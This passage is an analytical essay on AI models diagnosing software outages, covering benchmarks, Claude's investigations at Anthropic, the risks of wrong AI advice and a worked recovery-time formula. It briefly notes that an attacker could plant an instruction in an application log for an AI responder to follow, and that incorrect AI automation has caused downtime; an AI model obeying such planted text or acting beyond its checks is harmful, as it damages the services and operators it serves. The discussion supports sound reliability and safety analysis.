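GPT-6.1 Sol is probably better than GPT-5.5, but by less than the gap in the table. Sol only had to name the component, which is easier than also giving the reason and the time, and Bi and colleagues had excluded failures that left no visible evidence in the data. Still, Sol's 87% is far above the 5.5% expected from random guessing, and with a simpler program for querying the data, it scored almost as well in 45 seconds per case. Bi and colleagues did not give engineers the same cases, so nobody can tell from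 this score whether Sol diagnoses better than a responder would. They also could not afford to test the strongest models of the time, such as Anthropic's Fable.

The highest scores are on *RCA Bench*, a test made by the software vendor Edge Delta, where GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both reach 100%. But 24 models score above 90%, so the results barely distinguish the best ones.

### What the tests leave out

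An OpenRCA question lists every possible component and reason, and gives the half-hour in which the failure occurred and the number of root causes. The engineers in the Logstash incident had none of this information, and a list of possible causes that included Snoopy would have revealed much of the answer. Bi and colleagues also excluded failures with more than one fault, which probably rules out cases like Sillito and Kutomi's incident with three contributing conditions.

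The faults are also easier to locate than many real ones. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that in most cases in public collections, the faulty service had the most prominent symptom. A program can find such a service by looking for the largest deviation. One program that does this, without a language model, named the right component in 39% of Bi and colleagues' cases.

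Recorded data also does not change while the AI works, so the AI cannot restart something to check its explanation, as the STELLA responders did, and the failure does not spread. In the AWS outage, the engineers would have earned full marks on such a test after 50 minutes, more than 13 hours before the outage ended. The tests also don't include attempts to deceive the AI. Budichenko points out that an attacker could make an application write a malicious instruction into its log, which an AI responder might read and follow.

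An AI may also reach the right answer without good grounds. OpenRCA 2.0, a successor to the original test, checks the steps as well as the answer, and *DataTrace* (2026) reports that a large share of the correct answers lacked support in the evidence. A lucky guess can end an outage as well as a sound diagnosis, but an engineer who learned the system from the AI's explanation would learn something false.

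Average scores also hide large differences between the systems being diagnosed. GPT-5.5 in Codex was right in 67% of cases from one demonstration shop but only 23% of cases from OpenRCA's market system. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn engineers against choosing a method for their own system based on its average score across many others.

*ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what responders do. It uses 142 sets of measurements from 63 incidents at Datadog, which sells monitoring tools, chosen from graphs that engineers shared in chat while responding. An AI model turned the graphs and discussions into 750 multiple-choice questions, and people checked the answers. The questions include whether a graph shows anything abnormal, when the trouble began, and whether a change in one graph came before a change in another.

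GPT-5 scored 62.7%, the best of the existing models. It is now an old model, so the comparison with human experts may be a more lasting result. Xie and colleagues calculated that a leading model, an expert or both were right 87.2% of the time. Evidently the model and the experts each got many questions right that the other got wrong. But a team could reach 87.2% only if it always knew which of the two to believe.

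### Knowledge of the particular system

Most faults in these tests are ordinary ones, such as an overloaded processor or a full disk. The AI was trained on many similar faults, but the system in which these occur is new to it.

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, requests in the telecom system slowed down. The AI attributed the slowdown to a machine whose count of network errors had jumped more than any other measurement. An engineer who knew the system would have ignored that count, because it always jumped under load. The real cause was a program whose processor use had risen from almost nothing, which was a smaller change but a much more unusual one.

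Huang and colleagues then let agents learn from earlier failures of the same system. After each diagnosis, the agent saw the correct answer and wrote notes on useful steps and misleading signs. It kept a new note only if the note improved its results on the cases that prompted it and didn't worsen them on others. GPT-5.5's average score across two collections rose from 51.2% to 66.0%, and the average for four models rose from 36.1% to 59.0%. Showing GPT-5.5 three similar past investigations instead of notes lowered its score to 45.3%, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that raw records of old incidents can mislead an agent.

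Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tested whether lessons from failures in one system help an AI diagnose failures in another. They used OpenRCA's market system, which exists in two copies with the same structure. An AI studied failures in one copy, together with their causes, and wrote rules for telling the faults apart. With these rules, GPT-5.2 completely solved 28 of the 78 failures in the other copy, up from 11 without them.

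Gopal and Krishnan had also given the model a five-step procedure for working through the evidence, which did not help. Without any rules, the model solved 11 failures with the procedure and 22 without it, though that difference may be due to chance. Bi and colleagues found something similar on three cheaper models. Programs that left the investigation to the model named the right component in 65 to 77% of cases, compared with 16 to 53% for published agents whose makers had prescribed some of the steps.

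One of their cases suggests why. An inventory program had stopped receiving requests, so it produced no errors, while the shopping-cart program that called it produced many. One agent, following a fixed procedure that didn't include checking the logs, identified the cart program as the cause. The same model without the procedure searched the logs, found that the cart's connections to the inventory program were failing, and correctly identified the inventory program.

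This matches the Dutch naval research on people, in which system knowledge also helped more than support for search strategy. Even a generally skilled AI responder therefore still needs to know the system. In both of these experiments, the AI learned about the system from past failures whose real causes somebody had confirmed. A new AI-designed system has no such history, so its AI responder would start out like the agents that had learned nothing yet, at the time when its operators also know least.

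### Two investigations at Anthropic

In a talk at QCon London on 17 March 2026, Palcuie described how Claude handled failures in a real service. He said it did better than he would have in one investigation, but regularly misread one kind of failure. He did not say which Claude model was involved in either case.

On 31 December, requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began to fail with internal errors, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. He had already written it a guide to how a request travels through Anthropic's system, and a shared file described where the company keeps its data. Claude found that the errors came from the code that processes images. That code had been running for weeks, so a new release was unlikely to be the cause. Claude opened some of the failed requests and noticed that the errors occurred when a request contained exactly 22 images.

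Claude then looked up who was sending them. About 200 accounts had begun to send 22 images that evening. They belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts that somebody had been creating at nine a minute, with the same pattern of email address. The other 3,800 had not sent anything yet. Claude concluded that this was fraud and that Palcuie should stop looking at the errors. He says he would otherwise have reported a bug to the team in charge of that code, and would not have called in the people who deal with abusive accounts on New Year's Eve.

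Each step was a fairly simple search, but together the searches covered error records, source code, request contents and account data. Few engineers would have checked all of these for what looked like a minor bug. Nobody had told Claude to expect fraud, so this is good evidence that an AI responder can diagnose an unfamiliar failure when it has access to the data. Palcuie chose the story because it astonished him, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

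Claude kept mistaking the loss of a cache for a shortage of servers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. For every token, the model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which it needs again for each token that follows. These lists never change, so the servers save them in a KV cache. Without the cache, a 1,000-token reply would take about 500,000 of these computations instead of 1,000, not counting those for the user's question.

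The servers first make one pass over everything the user has sent and fill the cache, which engineers call prefill. Then they write the reply token by token, using the cache. If they lose the cache, they have to repeat the prefill for a great many conversations. Palcuie's graph apparently counts these prefill requests, which would explain why it doubles even if no more people than usual are using Claude.

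A rush of new users would produce much the same graph, and in most systems it would be the more likely explanation. A count of incoming user messages should distinguish the two, since it would stay flat if the servers had only lost their cache. More servers would help with a rush, but after a cache loss engineers need to find out what happened to the cache and whether they can save any of it. Palcuie could prevent this particular mistake by adding a note to Claude's instructions, but he expected Claude to keep confusing correlation with causation in situations no note covered.

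Older models often made this kind of mistake. Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, examined 1,675 attempts at OpenRCA by five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 40% of the attempts the model mistook a symptom for the cause, and in 71% it misinterpreted the data. Warning one of the models about these errors beforehand made no meaningful difference. Kim and colleagues put much of the blame on the agent program all five models shared.

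Newer models probably do better. GPT-6 Luna ranked lowest of the six models that Bi and colleagues tested, yet it found the real source of the failure in the inventory case in all three attempts when it was given a summary of the evidence. The most conspicuous errors in that case also came from a program that wasn't the source, but the log showed which connection had failed, and Palcuie's graph has no such direct clue.

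### Advice that a responder cannot judge

InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* describes research in which, compared with having no AI, people did substantially better with correct diagnostic recommendations from AI and significantly worse with misleading ones. The article gives no figures, so it isn't clear which effect was larger.

The harm from wrong AI advice depends on how long a responder takes to notice that it is wrong. Suppose correct advice saves her 25 minutes, and wrong advice delays her by an hour because she follows it to the end before starting again. If *p* is the probability that the advice is right, following it saves time on average when 25*p* is greater than 60(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above about 71%. A colleague who knows the system well enough to reject wrong advice after ten minutes would save time on average as long as *p* is above about 29%.

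On these figures, even a responder who could not judge the advice would save time with an AI that was right 87% of the time, as GPT-6.1 Sol was in the RCAtlas cases. If the AI were right 45% of the time, she would lose about 22 minutes per incident on average, while her better-informed colleague would still save about six. The AI is also likely to be wrong most often about unusual failures, which she is least able to judge. An average score could therefore make its advice look safer than it is for the failures where she most needs help.

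She could ask the AI several times and check whether its answers agree. This is useful with a weaker model, because GPT-6 Luna solved about a third of Bi and colleagues' cases on some attempts but not on others. GPT-6.1 Sol was inconsistent in this way on only 7 to 8% of cases, and when it got a case wrong once, it usually got it wrong every time. If a strong model repeats a mistake, asking again will make her more confident in the wrong answer.

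A better check is to ask what else should be true if the diagnosis is right, and then look. A responder who knew nothing about caches could still have asked Claude whether more people were using the service. She would have had to think of the question, but that takes much less knowledge than finding the cause.

A harmless mitigation can also limit the harm from poor judgement. If wrong advice leads only to a ten-minute rollback that changes nothing, the responder loses ten minutes, even if they couldn't have told that the advice was wrong. AI advice is therefore safer for people who don't understand the system when it recommends a generic mitigation.

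### An AI responder that depends on the failed service

Palcuie's biography for the talk describes his job as having to "fix Claude without Claude when it goes down". On New Year's Eve only some requests were failing, so Claude could still investigate its own service. In a complete outage, he would have had to investigate without it, unless Anthropic kept a separate copy running elsewhere.

Companies that rent their AI from a provider have a similar problem. Their AI responder stops working if the provider fails, and it may also stop if the company's own network or login system fails, or if a cloud that the company and the provider share does. Suppose a company has 200 incidents a year and its AI is unavailable 0.5% of the time. If the AI's downtime is unrelated to the incidents, the company handles about one incident a year without AI. If ten of the 200 incidents are failures of a data centre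 that the AI also needs, the company handles those ten without AI as well. They are only 5% of the incidents, but data centre failures tend to affect many services at once, so they could easily account for a much larger share of the outage time.

A second model that runs elsewhere would reduce the risk, and it need not be the best available. In Artificial Analysis's May results, Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough for a company to run on its own machines, scored 37%, while the leading model scored 47%. The backup would need its own copy of the system's maps, notes and recent measurements, since models do much worse without information about the system. It would also need working tools; in the AWS outage, it would have had to wait, as the engineers did, until the internal tools worked again.

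### An AI that diagnoses its own design

An AI responder might also be the same model that designed the system, or a similar one. Neither OpenRCA nor RCAtlas can show whether this helps or hurts, because people designed the systems in them. The closest experiment is by Li and colleagues, whose operator installs applications and later repairs them. But the operator did not write the applications, and the researchers introduced the faults, so the faults did not come from the operator's misunderstandings. The arguments on both sides therefore rest on indirect evidence.

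A model diagnosing an outage may overlook the same error it overlooked in the design. Suppose the model wrote the shop's payment program on the false assumption that the database software closes unused connections automatically. When the same model reads the code during the outage, it may miss the error for the same reason. But it now also has evidence that the database is refusing connections, which it lacked when it wrote the program. A shared false assumption should therefore do more harm when a model reviews a design than when it diagnoses a failure. It is most dangerous when the evidence fits several explanations and the model chooses between them based on what it expects, as with the lost cache.

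This could also happen with Li and colleagues' operator. When it investigates a new fault, it considers only causes consistent with its own summary of the application. That saves time if the summary is right, but if it leaves out a dependency like the one between Snoopy and the log, the operator could exclude the real cause from the start.

When a model reviews its own code, the faults that reach users are also the ones it missed. If it writes a program with 100 faults and finds 90 of them, its success with ordinary faults is a poor guide to how well it will diagnose the remaining ten. Another model might find them more easily, although models with similar training may miss some of the same faults. The five models that Kim and colleagues tested came from several companies and still made many of the same errors, but that may be because they all used the same agent program.

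One reason to have the model that designed a system also diagnose its failures is its access to the design. It can record what it built and why, and Gopal and Krishnan's rules show how much knowledge of a particular system can help. But once the session is over, the model has only the files somebody saved, which a different model could also read. A company could therefore get most of this benefit, with less risk of shared blind spots, by having one model design the system and another diagnose it.

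The records could still pass on the designer's mistakes. A mistaken note that the database software closes unused connections would mislead any model that relied on it. Li and colleagues' system guards against a related problem by using a separate judge, whose checks the repairing agent cannot change to suit its own repair. Such checks can show that the shop's payments are failing even if every model involved relies on the mistaken note.

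Researchers could test whether AI models are worse at diagnosing failures in services they designed. Two models would each design several services, and the researchers would run these under heavy load until some failed. Both models would then diagnose all the failures from the same records. If each model did worse on its own services than the other model did, a company would have good reason not to use the model that designed a service to diagnose its outages.

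## A worked estimate of recovery time when operators do not understand the system

Nobody seems to have measured how long outages last when AI diagnoses them and the operators know little about the system. A formula with invented numbers can still show which of the disputed quantities affect recovery time most, and how good an AI responder would have to be to make up for what its operators don't know.

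### The formula

Suppose generic mitigations end a share *g* of a company's incidents in 20 minutes, before anyone knows the cause. An AI responder works on the rest and ends a share *a* of them in 10 minutes. When it fails, people take over after those 10 minutes, spend another 30 following its wrong lead, and then need 180*m* minutes to restore service. The multiplier *m* is 1 for operators who know the system (three hours) and 3 for those who don't (nine hours).

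mean time to mitigate = 20*g* + (1 − *g*)[10*a* + (1 − *a*)(40 + 180*m*)]

With *g* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.5, generic mitigations end 80 of every 100 incidents and the AI ends ten more, which leaves ten for people. With informed operators, each of those ten lasts 220 minutes, so the 100 incidents last a total of 1,600 + 100 + 2,200 = 3,900 minutes, an average of 39 minutes each. With uninformed operators, those ten last 580 minutes each, and the average rises to 75 minutes.

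| Mean time to mitigate, in minutes | Informed, *g* = 0.8 | Uninformed, *g* = 0.8 | Informed, *g* = 0.6 | Uninformed, *g* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ends 90% of the remaining incidents | 22.2 | 29.4 | 24.4 | 38.8 |
| AI ends half of them | 39 | 75 | 58 | 130 |
| AI ends none and always misleads (*a* = 0) | 60 | 132 | 100 | 244 |
| No AI, or the AI is down | 52 | 124 | 84 | 228 |

In this estimate, an AI that is down does less harm than one that is always wrong, because responders start investigating on their own immediately instead of losing 40 minutes to its wrong answers.

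With good AI (*a* = 0.9) and *g* = 0.8, the operators' ignorance adds only seven minutes to the average outage. If the AI is down, their ignorance adds 72 minutes, or 144 if generic mitigations end only 60% of incidents (*g* = 0.6). The lower *g* is probably more realistic when the AI is down, since a failure big enough to disable it may also disable the tools for rollbacks and moving traffic.

### How good the AI has to be

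Uninformed operators with AI recover as quickly on average as informed operators without it when 10*a* + 580(1 − *a*) = 180. This gives *a* = 400/570, or about 0.70. The share of generic mitigations does not affect this result, because in this formula they work equally well for both groups.

The result depends mainly on *m*, how many times longer uninformed people take. If they take three times as long, the AI has to spare them about 0.70 of the hard incidents to keep the average recovery time from rising. About two thirds would be enough if the AI gave no wrong leads. The required share falls to 0.56 if they take twice as long and rises to 0.82 if they take five times as long. The time lost to a wrong lead matters much less. Raising it from 30 minutes to 90 increases the required share only from 0.70 to 0.73.

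Informed operators benefit from much weaker AI. It shortens their average outage as soon as it ends more than 19% of the hard incidents.

Two companies at the 0.70 threshold would have the same average outage length, but their individual outages would be very different. In 100 incidents, the informed people without AI would have 20 outages of three hours each. The uninformed operators with AI would have 14 outages of ten minutes each and six of nearly ten hours (580 minutes). Customers who can put up with three hours without email or payments may not put up with ten.

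The long outages would also be rare enough to overlook. With 50 incidents a year, *g* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.9, an average of one incident a year would reach the operators. In about 36% of years none would, and the average outage in those years would last 18 minutes, compared with 52 for informed people without AI. A year of incident data therefore provides little evidence about the risk of a ten-hour outage.

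Even ordinary averages of recovery time can vary a lot by chance. *MTTR* (2024), a post on Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity, describes a simulation in which one month's 25 incidents averaged less than five minutes and the next month's averaged about 12, although nothing had changed.

### When AI also increases the number of incidents

If AI speeds up programming, a company may have more incidents as well as shorter ones. If the average outage fell from 52 minutes, the figure for informed people without AI, to 29.4 minutes, it would be 43% shorter. But with four times as many incidents, total downtime would more than double, from 52 minutes to about 118 for each incident the company had before.

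The fourfold figure comes from the increase in code changes that Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect, but incidents need not rise as fast. Google's *Introduction* to its reliability handbook attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. If only those outages quadrupled, the company would have 3.1 times as many incidents and about 91 minutes of downtime for every 52 before. This assumes each AI-written change is as likely to cause an outage as a change is now. That likelihood could fall with better automatic checks or rise if nobody understands the changes.

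Better diagnosis alone could not offset a fourfold rise in incidents. Even if the AI ended every hard incident in ten minutes, the average would be 18 minutes, and four times as many incidents would produce 72 minutes of downtime. Most of that downtime would come from the incidents that generic mitigations end in 20 minutes each. The company would have to make its rollbacks faster or prevent more failures, and neither depends much on what responders know during an outage.

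### Which numbers have evidence behind them

The value of *g* is a guess because records seldom show whether an incident ended before anyone found the cause. If 70% of outages follow a change, rollbacks could in principle end many of them, but the long Cloudflare and Microsoft outages also followed changes.

Companies report high success rates for AI responders, though mostly for familiar failures. In *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026), Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure Networking group, describes AI agents that run a very large cloud network. The agents resolved 96.6% of "qualified" incidents without human intervention, and average recovery time for the incidents they resolved fell from 10.2 hours to five minutes. Over six months, engineers extended the agents' authority from 12 categories of incident to 47. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports success rates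 above 90% for well-understood failures in a cloud network.

These figures support the assumption that AI can end some incidents within ten minutes. They are a poor guide to *a*, which covers only the incidents that generic mitigations failed to resolve. Many of the qualified incidents probably had a standard remedy and would belong in *g*. Malik does not report what share of all incidents qualified.

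A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, covers XiHe, a system that assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year. XiHe was 94.6% accurate but cut the time to find root causes by only 25.8%. According to the review, every such report from a live service comes from the company that built the agent, and nobody has independently replicated the results.

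Changes in recovery time offer another way to estimate *a*. In the formula, with informed operators and *g* = 0.8, the 10% cut in Google's A/B test corresponds to *a* of about 0.31, well below the 0.70 threshold. *Diviner* (2026) reports that engineers took 52% less time from detection to mitigation when they used an AI agent of that name, which corresponds to *a* of about 0.83, above the threshold.

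Neither measures *a* cleanly. Google's tool only suggested a cause, and engineers did the rest. *Diviner* compares incidents in which engineers used the agent with incidents in which they didn't, and they may have used it for the kinds of failure it handles best. The 95% confidence interval, from 45.7% to 57.9%, accounts for chance variation but not for any such difference between the incidents.

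In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a test of diagnosis, the older models scored between 0.67 and 0.72 on a demonstration shop, close to the threshold. GPT-5 was right in 68% of cases but gathered all the necessary evidence in only 39%, mostly because it stopped investigating too early. An operator who knew the system might notice the missing evidence. Newer models score higher on some tests, but those scores measure correct answers rather than the restored services that *a* measures.

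The nearest published figure for *m* also comes from Google, which reports that responders with a playbook recover roughly three times as fast as those who improvise. This figure is based on practical experience with written preparation and does not separate what people know from what they can look up. The control-panel experiments and the comparison of developers who knew their code well or badly gave ratios between about two and five, on much smaller problems. Three is therefore plausible for a large service, but no better supported than two or four. An AI that fails to find the cause may still answer questions about the system, as the Dutch navy's help facility did, and this could bring *m* closer to two.

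The 180 minutes may be too low. In a 2024 survey by PagerDuty, which sells incident management software, the average incident took 175 minutes to resolve. That average covers both easy and hard incidents, and the corresponding figure in the formula is 52 minutes. To reach an average of 175 with *g* = 0.8, informed people would need about 13 hours for each hard incident. The threshold for *a* would hardly change, at 0.67, but every hard outage would last over four times as long, and knowledge would save correspondingly more time.

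### What understanding is worth

Reducing *m* from 3 to 1 saves six hours in every incident that reaches the operators. With 50 incidents a year and *g* = 0.8, a company has five such incidents a year if *a* is 0.5 and one if *a* is 0.9. If a minute of downtime costs $5,000, understanding the system is worth $9 million a year at *a* = 0.5 and $1.8 million at *a* = 0.9. Both figures double if *g* is 0.6.

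The figure of $5,000 a minute is an assumption, and published estimates vary widely. In a survey of 1,000 managers and senior developers, PagerDuty (2026) found that 68% of organisations lose more than $300,000 an hour, or $5,000 a minute, during incidents. Splunk's *The Hidden Costs of Downtime* (2026) puts the cost at $15,000 a minute for the world's 2,000 largest companies, and New Relic (2025) reports a median of $33,333 a minute for high-impact outages. All three companies sell tools that promise to reduce downtime, and their figures rely on customers' and other businesses' estimates of their own losses.

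Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) suggests lower costs for many organisations. In its survey, 57% said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000 in total, and the other 43% did not. At $5,000 a minute, an outage would pass that total after 20 minutes.

The main expense in keeping people informed is paying for their time. The median American software developer earned $135,980 a year in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) shows that wages are 69.2% of what private employers spend on professional staff, so a developer costs about $196,500 a year. The $9 million would pay for about 46 developers, and the $1.8 million for about nine.

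The amount of time each engineer would need is a guess. If each spent a tenth of the year studying the system and practising on it, $1.8 million would cover about 90 engineers and $9 million about 460. A company whose AI ended 90% of the hard incidents could afford to keep several on-call teams well informed, but not an engineering department of a thousand. Some of the time may already be available, since Malik reports that the AI agents freed 40% of the on-call engineers' time, which his group used to improve the network.

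If downtime cost only $500 a minute, understanding would be worth $180,000 a year at *a* = 0.9, less than the cost of one developer. If downtime stayed at its original cost but AI-written code raised the number of incidents from 50 a year to 200, four would reach the operators even at *a* = 0.9, and understanding would be worth $7.2 million a year. A company that uses AI both to write code and to answer alerts could therefore need people who understand the system almost as much as a company with a quarter of the incidents and a much weaker AI responder.

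### What the formula leaves out

The tenth hour of an outage often does more harm than the first, but the price is the same for both. A shop's customers may come back after 20 minutes but buy elsewhere after a day, and a hospital can manage on paper only for a limited time. Delay can also make an attack worse. About a third of the security leaders in Splunk's survey said that people often mistake attacks at first for ordinary IT faults, which gives the attackers time to get further into the network.

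If harm grew with the square of an outage's length, a 580-minute outage would do about ten times as much harm as a 180-minute one. Uninformed operators would then need an AI that ended about 90% of the hard incidents, instead of 70%, to keep average harm as low as informed people would without AI. For a service whose users can't wait, a responder with an acceptable average recovery time could still fall far short of what is needed.

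The formula also counts only 30 lost minutes as the harm from a wrong AI diagnosis. Half of the technology executives in the same survey said incorrect AI automation had caused downtime at their companies. If each failed attempt did three hours of damage, the threshold would rise from 0.70 to 0.76. Operators who knew the system might stop some of these attempts before any damage occurred.

They might also choose generic mitigations better, which the formula ignores by giving both groups the same *g*. Suppose uninformed operators ended only 70% of incidents with generic mitigations, because they hesitated over a rollback or drained the wrong location. At *a* = 0.9, their average outage would last 34 minutes instead of 29, and understanding would be worth about $3 million a year instead of $1.8 million. Engineers who understand a system may also prevent some incidents, which would add to the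 value of understanding even in a year when the AI handled every alert.
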